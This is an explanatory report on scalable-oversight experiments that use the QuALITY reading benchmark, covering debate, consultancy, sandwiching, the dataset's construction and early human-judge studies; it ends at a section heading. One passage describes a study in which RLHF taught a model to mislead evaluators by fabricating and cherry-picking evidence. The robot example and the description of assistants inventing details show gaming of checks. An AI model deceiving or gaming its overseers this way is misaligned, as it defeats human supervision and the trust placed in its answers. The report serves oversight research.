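# QuALITY and scalable oversight: what reading-comprehension tests measure and how they relate to general capability

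## What is scalable oversight, and what would a test of it measure?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they are more capable than the people or models judging them. Researchers test proposed methods in experiments where a weaker party has to work out whether a stronger one is right. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a 2021 multiple-choice test about stories and articles of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Researchers also use QuALITY as an ordinary benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. The two uses produce different numbers, and a high score in one need not be a good result in the other.

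The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treats the difficulty mainly as a shortage of time. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally the robot would learn from the verdict a user would reach after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Designers instead use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from time to ability by focusing on systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand." This makes the problem harder, because more hours would help a supervisor who is merely busy but may do nothing for one who lacks the skill to see the mistake.

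Oversight methods remain largely experimental. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists giving weaker overseers more computing power and having capable systems debate one another among the common approaches, and warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The case for any method therefore depends heavily on how well the experiments measure what they are meant to.

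### Why it matters that a supervisor cannot check the answer

Part of the trouble arises in training. Developers commonly turn a raw language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The procedure depends on raters being able to recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that they can do this only for some tasks. A person can label an image, and can recognise a good backflip by a robot without being able to steer the robot through one. But an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, even when they can see the whole answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues,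 2023) says that RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY to show that RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it much more accurate. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to pick an answer and argue for it, then applied RLHF. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. After RLHF, they approved the model's answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward used in training, but the answers were barely more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators' approval of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one of the rewards. The model had learned tactics such as fabricating evidence and selecting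 only the evidence that supported its answer. It is old and weak by today's standards, so the size of the effect is no guide to current systems. The mechanism is more general, since it requires only a gap between what raters approve and what is correct.

The same weakness causes trouble when people use the system after training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes oversight as a training method, which should make honesty the model's best policy, from oversight that catches false statements when the model makes them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a user who must decide whether to accept an argument they could not have produced. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because the explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer,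 and a plausible one can mislead.

Their remedy is to replace one large judgement with small checks. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all J of its requirements. An organiser who checks one requirement at random will expose a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is, and repeated checks raise that probability. But each application needs its own guarantee of this kind, and it is hard to see what would provide one for a question about why a character in a story lied.

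### Judges, protocols, debate and consultancy

In this literature, the *judge* is the weaker person or model who decides which answer is correct. Early experiments used human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models instead, which is cheaper and faster. A *protocol* is the fixed procedure by which a stronger system's help reaches the judge. It specifies who speaks and in what order, what the judge may see, and when the judge must decide.

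*Debate* has received more experimental study than any other protocol. In Irving and colleagues' version, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the line of argument the debaters contest, rather than survey every fact about holidays. Most of the experiments covered here use a simpler arrangement in which the experimenter assigns each debater one of two opposing answers to defend.

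Everything depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Let the judge be a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, which is to say in a feasible number of steps. Working alone on a question q, the judge can settle problems in the class P. If a single system submits an answer x for checking, the reachable problems are those for which some x makes H(q, x) come out true, the class NP. With an opponent who may reply y, the first debater wins if

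∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "for some" or "for every", and a debate of polynomial length between perfect players reaches the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any game of polynomial length. So in theory a limited judge can referee contestants far stronger than itself. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy: real debaters do not play perfectly, and whether human judges follow a debate well enough is something only experiments can settle.

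In *consultancy*, the judge hears from and can question one adviser, who argues for an assigned answer. The experimenter assigns the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge does not know which. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one unreliable expert and nobody else is there to object. Kenton and colleagues also tried *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

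Much of the interest in these protocols is in using them for training, but experiments usually run them on models that have already been trained. Kenton and colleagues followed earlier work in doing this and treat the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how good a training signal the protocol would give.

### Sandwiching

Oversight is hard to test on a system that is more capable than everyone who might supervise it, because nobody could check the supervisors' work. To get around this, Bowman and colleagues used *sandwiching*, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts take no part until the end, when they check the result.

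Bowman and colleagues use medical advice to illustrate scalable oversight. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get the model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. They might, for instance, try many prompts and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and for reasonable-sounding reasons. Once they are satisfied, clinicians review the model's behaviour and compare it with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. If the clinicians find that the non-experts were mistaken, the researchers revise the method and start again. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt, because no human expert could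 correct their mistakes with a system that surpassed all human experts.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, with the same three roles, and measures a method by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Kenton and colleagues also made the second change, which is much less expensive and allows the use of existing multiple-choice tests such as QuALITY. But without experts, the experiment can't show how well an expert could have got the same model to perform.

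### Three different scores

Experiments with an answer key can produce several percentages that look alike. In an invented example with 100 questions, a judge working alone gets 55 right, a strong model working alone gets 90 right, and the judge gets 75 right with the model's help under some protocol.

| Score | Definition | In the example | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo accuracy | Share of questions the model answers correctly on its own | 90% | Benchmark leaderboards |
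| Judge accuracy | Share of questions the judge decides correctly under a given protocol | 75% | Oversight experiments |
| Protocol gain | Judge accuracy under the protocol minus the same judge's accuracy without it | 20 points | Oversight experiments that also test the judge alone |

A leaderboard would show only the model's score of 90. If a new model scored 96, the leaderboard would change, but the judge might do better, worse or no differently with the new model's help. A more capable model can find better evidence for a right answer, but it can also make a better case for a wrong one. Even in the original example, there must be at least 15 questions that the model answers correctly alone but the judge gets wrong with its help, which is a failure of the protocol rather than of the model's ability.

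Judge accuracy also needs to be reported with its baseline. A judge who scores 70 alone and 75 with help has the same judge accuracy as the one in the example but a quarter of the protocol gain. Bowman and colleagues published results for the human alone, the model alone and the human with the model, so a reader can work out all three scores. Experiments on debate often compare it with consultancy instead. The difference between those two protocols is not a protocol gain in the sense used here, because the judge has help in both.

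The result also depends on what information the judge has when working alone. If the judge cannot read the story a question is about, any protocol that lets debaters quote from it supplies missing text as well as arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the unaided judge a weak baseline for this reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran two baselines on their reading tasks, one where the judge has none of the text and one where the judge has all of it.

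A judge can also get a high score without any oversight. In the example, a judge who took the model's word every time would get 90 right and show a gain of 35 points. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise this objection to using judge accuracy as a measure, noting that current models mostly choose to argue for the correct answer. Assigning the answers partly prevents this. If the experimenter assigns the wrong answer in half of the cases, a judge who believes every consultant will be right exactly half the time, so blind trust produces no gain.

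### Why the experiments need an answer key

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the right answers, but scalable oversight matters most where nobody knows them. The experimenters therefore keep the answer key and withhold it from the judge, which puts the judge in roughly the position of a future supervisor. They can then count how often the judge is confidently wrong, whereas outside the laboratory such errors would go unnoticed until they did damage.

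Researchers hope that a protocol that works repeatedly where people can check the answers will also work where they cannot. This is an extrapolation, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that mechanisms that succeed in such experiments may work well only in domains where a known answer is available. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to estimate a model's accuracy without an answer key. It uses specialists who cannot identify the correct answer to a question that crosses several fields but can say that a particular option is wrong, and it combines many of these partial verdicts into an estimate. Even so, the researchers first validated their estimates on popular benchmarks, where the answers are known.

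The questions for this kind of experiment therefore need a trustworthy answer key, and they must be questions that the judge answers badly alone and the helper can answer better. With a long text, the experimenter can arrange the last two conditions by giving the helper the whole text and the judge either a few minutes with it or no access. Michael and colleagues used only fictional stories from QuALITY for their debates, so that judges could not rely on what they already knew.

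## How was QuALITY built, and what does it take to answer it?

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") to test whether language models can understand long documents, at a time when most of the best models could read only a few hundred words at once. Their paper compares models with human readers and doesn't include a judge or protocol. They set the 45-second limit to pick out difficult questions, and it later became useful in oversight research. QuALITY suits oversight experiments well because it has an answer key and many questions that a hurried reader gets wrong. A year later, co-author Samuel Bowman led the sandwiching experiment described above.

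The most established test of long-text reading at the time was NarrativeQA, which used entire books and film scripts averaging about 63,000 tokens. Its question writers worked from summaries to keep the task manageable. More than 60% of the questions asked who or what, and fewer than 10% asked for a reason. Models also had to write their own answers, which are hard to score well automatically. Pang and colleagues built QuALITY from shorter texts that people could read in full, with multiple-choice questions that are easy to mark.

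### From a story to an answer key

The texts run from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens and average 5,159. Most are science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, taken from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The rest are *Slate* magazine articles and a small group of other texts. Around 40% of the Gutenberg works were too long, so the researchers used only part of each.

| Source | Texts | Questions | HARD questions | Share HARD |
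|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 285 | 5,038 | 2,757 | 54.7% |
| *Slate* | 66 | 1,156 | 461 | 40.0% |
| Other | 30 | 543 | 142 | 26.2% |
| All | 381 | 6,737 | 3,360 | 49.9% |

The researchers hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text. Each read the whole text and wrote ten four-option questions, which gave 20 questions per text before filtering. The writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that careful readers found clear and answered as intended but most hurried readers got wrong. After each round, they also learned which of their wrong options had tempted readers most.

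Five annotators then attempted each question under a time limit. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. An unanswered question counted as wrong. To check that annotators were trying, the researchers added to every batch of ten one question of their own that a single keyword search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line. Annotators got 83.8% of these right, compared with 48.2% of the writers' questions.

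Other annotators read the whole text without a time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Three people did this for each text in the training set and five for each text in the development and test sets, which researchers use to evaluate models. After each question, they reported whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader would need to answer it, and which wrong option was closest to being right.

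The writer's intended answer and each untimed annotator's answer counted as one vote each, and an option became the official answer, or gold label, only if it won more than half the votes. With three annotators and one writer, a two–two split eliminated the question. The researchers also dropped any question that most annotators considered ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions. In about 4% of cases, the vote did not support the writer's answer.

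The answer key therefore records what careful readers agree on. That is probably the best standard available for a question about a character's feelings, which no external fact can settle. Annotators earned 50 cents for each answer that matched the majority, which gave them a reason to agree. But they worked separately, so they could match the majority only by reading well or by guessing what others would think.

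The timed answers did not affect the answer key. They only determined which questions went into QuALITY-HARD, the set that at least three of the five timed annotators got wrong. The remaining questions form the EASY half. This split is less sharp than the labels suggest. If every question had been equally difficult, with a 48.2% chance that any one annotator would get it right, a majority would still have been wrong on about 53% of questions (this calculation is not in the paper). Annotators also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so a question of the same difficulty was more likely to count as HARD if it came early. But the label reflects a real difference, because people who had read the whole text also did worse on HARD questions, as did nearly all the models.

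### How well people and early models did

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues recruited three new annotators for each of 20 texts and compared their majority answers with the answer key. The majority was right on 93.5% of the 367 questions, including 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97.0% of the EASY ones. A single reader would probably score slightly lower than a majority of three. During the main data collection, individual annotators agreed with the key 91.2% of the time, even though their own votes had helped to set it.

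The best model at release scored 55.4%, where random guessing would score 25%. On HARD questions, the best score was 46.7%. The top model overall could not read a whole text, so a separate program ranked the sentences by how closely they related to the question and gave the model about 300 words of them. Models that could accept several thousand tokens did worse, and the researchers suspected that those models had seen too few long texts in training. Length is no longer much of an obstacle. *PEEK* (2026), a study of systems that answer many questions about the same material, calls QuALITY's texts "very short" and the test relatively easy.

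### One question

Here is a HARD question from the dataset: "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" The options, in paraphrase, are:

- She sees it as a last chance to grow closer to her father.
- She regrets reacting to it before she had watched all of it.
- She is upset that it glorifies the military.
- She is frustrated by its token use of a Mexican family.

The second option is correct. Someone with 40 seconds would probably search for "Chevrolet" and read the text around the first result. But the correct answer implies that Sara reacted to part of the ad and later wished she had waited. A reader who finds only her first reaction could easily choose one of the two complaints about the ad's content. To answer reliably, the reader must also find the later passage and recognise that it reflects her settled view.

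Many of the questions involve interpretation of this kind. Pang and colleagues discuss one about how a character named Meredith feels towards the rest of a crew. The reader must infer her feelings from the text, choose the best description of them, and keep track of how several characters relate to one another. The researchers sorted 500 random questions by the reasoning they seemed to need, allowing more than one type per question. About a third involved choosing the best description, 31.2% explaining why something happened, and 27.8% interpretation or symbolism. Only 2.4% were about a location and 2.2% about a number. The sorting is approximate because the researchers read only the questions and answer options, not the full texts.

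### Does QuALITY measure understanding of a whole text?

Some shortcuts barely beat guessing. Choosing the option with the largest share of words that also appear in the text, for example, gets 26.6% of questions right.

Models can also answer many of the questions without the text. When Pang and colleagues gave models only the questions and options, the best one scored 43.3%. The same model scored 55.4% with excerpts, and the researchers took the small difference of 12.1 points as a sign that models were making poor use of what they read. The result also means that the wording of the options hints at the right answer, at least for a model already trained on thousands of similar questions. The timed annotators, who could search the text for 40 seconds, got 48.2% of the writers' questions right, though that figure includes questions the researchers later discarded. On HARD questions, the model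 without the text scored 38.2%, perhaps because questions that are easy to guess from the options tend to fall in the EASY half.

A model might also know the story already. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) turned QuALITY into a test of memory. Many questions make sense only to someone with the text at hand, such as those asking what "the author" thinks, so the researchers added the title and author to each question. They then used a stronger model to generate 455 million tokens of new text about 265 of QuALITY's articles and stories, and trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on it. Without seeing the originals during the test, the trained model improved by 80% as much as it would have with access to them. This took deliberate and very intensive training, so it does not show that ordinary models have memorised the stories. But a correct answer does not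 prove that a model has just read and understood the text, particularly since most of the texts are freely available online.

The harder issue is how much of the text a question requires. Pang and colleagues asked their writers for questions that depend on the whole text, but the untimed annotators' ratings give only modest evidence that they got them. Annotators judged that a reader needed at least a third of the text in 26.1% of ratings for HARD questions and 21.7% for EASY ones. If HARD questions were hard because they drew on much more of the text, the gap should be wider. For HARD questions, annotators judged that a sentence or two would be enough in around 19% of ratings, and a long paragraph or two in about 55%. The ratings are also noisy. Agreement between annotators was 0.12 on how much text was needed, compared with 0.71 on the reading questions themselves, on a scale where 1 is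 perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Pang and colleagues concluded from an experiment that the questions require reasoning over the full passage, not just excerpts. They selected sentences for the model by their similarity to the correct answer, which no real system could do because it would need to know the answer first. Even with this advantage, the best model reached only 78.3%, about 15 points below people. However, the models saw only about 300 words and were weak readers by later standards, so they may have failed to understand an excerpt that would have been enough for a person.

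An, Gong and colleagues (2023) came to a different view when they prepared a set of 202 QuALITY questions about long stories for *L-Eval*, their collection of long-text tests. They found that most questions could be answered by extracting paragraphs from the text. They did not give a percentage or describe how they tested this, so the finding is best read as their judgement after working closely through the questions. To make the set more demanding, they added a few questions that require the entire text, such as how many words the story contains. Counting words requires the whole story but no understanding of it, which shows how difficult QuALITY's original aim was.

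Later results with a stronger model partly support Pang and colleagues. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on QuALITY's development set, giving it either the whole text or selected passages up to a fixed length. Accuracy rose steadily as the model received more text, peaking at 91.2% with the full text. This does not necessarily mean that the questions draw on many parts of the story. The selection methods looked for passages resembling the question, so they may have missed a decisive paragraph that the full text always includes. Sara's regret, for instance, might appear in a passage that never mentions Chevrolet. Laitenberger and colleagues largely explain the full text's advantage this way.

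QuALITY seems to measure mainly the ability to find the relevant part of a long text and interpret it correctly, though a minority of questions depend on much more of the text. This is narrower than its creators hoped, but it helps explain why the test appeals to oversight researchers. When a paragraph or two is enough to answer a question, a debater can quote that passage to a judge who has not found it or cannot see it. On questions that depend on the whole story, a short quotation may mislead even if it is accurate.

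The answer key is good but contains some errors. An and colleagues corrected or deleted questions with annotation errors but did not report how many. In an oversight experiment, a judge who answered such a question correctly would be scored as wrong, and a judge whom a debater had persuaded to accept the key's wrong answer would be scored as right.

### How GPQA differs

QuALITY's questions are difficult mainly for people who lack the time or permission to read the text. GPQA, a science test also used in oversight experiments, is difficult because it requires specialist knowledge. According to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public version of the test, experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions to be too hard to answer with basic internet searches. The full set has 448 questions, according to Mercor's *GPQA Diamond*. Model comparisons often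 use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that Epoch AI (2024) describes as harder and higher-quality.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives GPQA accuracies of 65% for experts with doctoral-level training and 34% for skilled non-experts, who could use the web. More reading time turns a poor judge of QuALITY questions into a good one, but on GPQA non-experts trail experts by 31 points even with web access. These non-experts are closer to the supervisors Bowman and colleagues had in mind, who lack skill rather than time. However, GPQA answers are harder to verify. Three ordinary readers can check a QuALITY answer in an hour, but when experts in the right field miss about a third of GPQA questions, it can be hard to tell an expert's mistake from an error in the answer key. Epoch AI also now considers GPQA clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish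 between them.

Kenton and colleagues used both QuALITY and GPQA. On QuALITY, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. On the ordinary version of GPQA, the debaters had no extra text, so any advantage over the judge had to come from their knowledge and reasoning ability.

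## Does help let readers short of time answer correctly?

The earliest oversight experiments on QuALITY let judges see the story but gave them only a few minutes, too little time to read it. The helper knew the whole text, so the difference in reading time stood in for a difference in expertise. Overlapping teams, including several of QuALITY's creators, ran three of these experiments in 2022. Two used written debates, which did not make judges more accurate. In the other, people questioned a chat assistant and did much better than they did alone.

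### One argument for each side

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used human debaters because language models of the time handled long texts poorly. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the text. The researchers cut every question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

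One question asks how Si, a space pilot, showed humility. The correct answer is that he did not expect to be a celebrity at a fashionable bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real line in which Si would have liked something more tangible than the watch, to argue that he cared nothing for status symbols. A judge who doesn't know the story could easily find this convincing.

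The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a reading test. They could study the question for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the passage and any help their condition allowed, followed by 30 seconds to settle on an answer. Clicking a quotation took them to its place in the passage. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and nobody answered the same question twice.

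The researchers had two ways of identifying a tempting wrong option. Either most of QuALITY's hurried annotators had chosen it, or most of its careful readers had named it the most plausible wrong answer. About half the options met both criteria. Accuracy in each group was as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| What judges saw | Both criteria | Hurried annotators only | Careful readers only |
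|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Passage and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Quotations improved accuracy in every group, and adding the arguments then reduced it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. They reported no significance test for this comparison, so the drops may be noise.

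Slightly more time would probably not have helped. In a pilot with other judges, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the main judges typically answered in under a minute when they had quotations. But even two minutes is far too short to read a story of this length.

Judges who said they read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who said they did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 91 judges who completed the survey, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges were slightly more likely to choose the answer with the longer argument, although correct arguments were not longer than incorrect ones.

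Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they were written independently. Neither writer had to answer the other, so nobody pointed out what an argument had left out. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on each side answering the other, because that gives an opponent the chance to expose a lie.

### Adding counter-arguments

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a second turn, in which professional writers read the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument to each, with further quotations if they wanted. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers for a pilot and keeping the 16 who performed best.

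These judges gave two verdicts on each question, one after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. In the comparison condition, they saw the passage and the quotations from both rounds but none of the arguments. They could also abstain. At first, the payments made answering worthwhile for a judge who was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

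| Worth answering if | Help, besides the passage | First verdict: correct / wrong / abstained | Second verdict: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0% | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8% | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0% | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1% | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0% |

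With the lower threshold, judges who saw arguments were wrong about three points more often, but with the higher one, the arguments barely changed the share of wrong answers. Counter-arguments had little effect at either threshold. Under the higher threshold, correct answers rose by 4.1 points between the two verdicts, but they also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw only the extra quotations.

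The researchers tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the same judges across conditions. After removing abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the payment threshold, and no interaction between them. The degrees of freedom for a companion test on judges' confidence imply that it covered only 13 judges. An analysis of that size could easily miss a difference of a few points, so the result is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The same judges also gave both verdicts, so the first may have influenced the second. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, with separate conditions in which the judge sees only the opening.

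Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. The researchers rated the arguments and counter-arguments for four stories, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. They also judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument.

They attribute the result to the kinds of questions asked. When one answer was plainly false, the writer defending the correct one could point to facts in the text. But on some questions, such as those about a story's mood, both answers were defensible and one was merely better. The two sides were then more evenly matched, and further argument could make the wrong answer look just as reasonable. Such questions are common in QuALITY, as Pang and colleagues' sorting of the questions suggested.

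Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate does not help with reading-comprehension questions, though it might help with highly technical ones. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one exchange of short written statements, in which the judge could not question either side.

### Questioning an assistant

Bowman and colleagues instead let participants ask a chat assistant anything about the story. The assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to be helpful, received the full text at the start of each conversation. Participants had five minutes per question and chose from all four of QuALITY's options. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the assistant would get fewer than three-quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answer.

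Five people answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Another five did the same with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that draws largely on practice papers for school, university and professional exams. MMLU had no time limit, because what participants lacked there was specialist knowledge. The results cover four of the five people in each group:

| | QuALITY | MMLU |
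|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| People alone, combined vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model, average | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |

For the best-of-20 score, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model chose the version that people would probably rate highest. The first model then answered using that reasoning. On MMLU, it also saw five sample questions with their answers. The combined vote pooled the four participants' answers and gave more weight to confident ones.

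The paper's two headline figures come from different rows of this table. The lead of about 10 points over the model is the gap between the average assisted participant's score and the model's best-of-20 score. The improvement of up to 36 points is for combined votes on QuALITY, which were 86.0% accurate with help and 50.0% without. For a single person, help raised accuracy by 28.2 points on QuALITY and 18.2 on MMLU.

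Participants could not have achieved these results by trusting the assistant blindly. Copying the model's direct answers on QuALITY would have gained them only about 11 points, so they must have drawn out better answers, rejected bad ones, or both. But with only 100 questions, sampling error on the assisted QuALITY average could be as much as four points, so the lead over the model is less certain than the gain over people working alone.

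In one sampled conversation, the participant had to identify the downside, apart from cost, of the night that Dennis, a space patrol captain, spent in a pleasure chamber. The participant first asked for the passage with the answer. The assistant said the visit had let a pirate escape, but the passage it quoted was mostly about a letter from Dennis's girlfriend. The participant then asked what the escape led to, and whether Dennis was mugged, had a girlfriend or went into rehab, details that distinguished the four options. The assistant said yes to the mugging, but then described Dennis's revenge on the pirate instead. The participant still chose the correct option, that Dennis missed a call-out, got into trouble with his employer and lost his girlfriend.

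Participants found it most useful to ask the assistant for quotations, which they could check against the story. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. The assistant was less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence. Parrish and colleagues considered such questions the hardest to settle by debate.

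MMLU participants had no text to check. One question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant restarted the conversation twice and asked about two of the styles separately. The assistant called democratic leadership the most productive in one reply and "participative" leadership in the other, but both times it ranked authoritarian leadership lower. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer in the key was authoritarian. Asking again can reveal contradictions in a model's replies, but it does not help when every reply rules out the right answer. At its highest confidence level, 99%, the combined vote was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

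The interface also showed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Someone supervising a system that nobody can check would not get this feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

### The participants left out

Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help. Both had beaten the model's best score, so they could not serve as the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment. The person excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89% alone, while the other four averaged 49%. In the MMLU group, the figures were 84% and 57%. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was an exceptionally fast reader and the other exceptionally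 good at trivia.

The exclusions make sense for that purpose. Five minutes was evidently enough for the fast reader, who scored close to QuALITY's untimed annotators. But the researchers decided whom to exclude after seeing the scores, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice people the assistant does not help. They did not publish assisted scores for either person. If the fast reader gained nothing from the assistant, including that person would lower the average gain on QuALITY from 28.2 points to 22.6 across all five participants (this calculation is not in the paper).

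That would still be a large improvement. But the finding applies only to people whom the time limit holds back, and it is based on just four of them. It also shows a weakness of using limited time to stand in for limited expertise, since five minutes can be nearly enough for some people while others are still guessing.

### Why did questioning help when written arguments did not?

Part of the difference comes from the baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who already had quotations chosen by someone who had read the whole story. The unaided participants in the assistant experiment had only the story. The single-turn debates also helped when compared with the passage alone, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points, though all of that gain seems to have come from the quotations.

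A large gap remains, and the number of options does not explain it. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, judges in the single-turn study rose from 36 with the passage alone to 43 with quotations and arguments on the largest group of questions. Participants in the assistant experiment rose from 31 to 69 (both conversions are this report's calculations). However, the debate studies selected questions with a tempting wrong answer, while Bowman and colleagues drew theirs at random.

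The helpers also had different aims. In the debates, half of the arguments came from writers paid to make a wrong answer convincing. The assistant made many mistakes, but nobody had instructed it to mislead. It is probably easier to get the truth from a cooperative but error-prone helper than to work out which of two skilled advocates is wrong. A system trying to deceive its supervisor would be more like the advocates, so success with the assistant is weak evidence about that case.

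Participants who questioned the assistant could also choose what information to ask for, such as evidence against a particular option, and could follow up on suspicious replies. The debate judges had to rely on what the writers chose to tell them. Time is a less likely explanation, because judges in the two-turn study had five minutes per verdict, compared with 90 seconds in the single-turn study, and still did no better with arguments than without.

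None of the three experiments isolated any of these differences. To separate them, an experiment would need to test the same judges and questions under several conditions, including an assistant secretly instructed to defend a wrong answer and debaters who reply to the judge's questions. It would also be useful to test an assistant that could supply only quotations, since these were the one kind of help that clearly worked in the single-turn study, and participants in the assistant experiment relied on them too. In a later debate experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 81% of the judges who answered a survey said they had mostly relied on quotes. Much of the assistant's value may therefore have come from finding the right passage quickly, and conversation may have added less than it seemed to.

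Michael and colleagues suggested another reason the 2022 debates failed. Judges who could skim the story themselves may have learned more that way than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. In their own debates, the researchers did not let the judge see the story.

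## Does debate help judges who cannot see the story?

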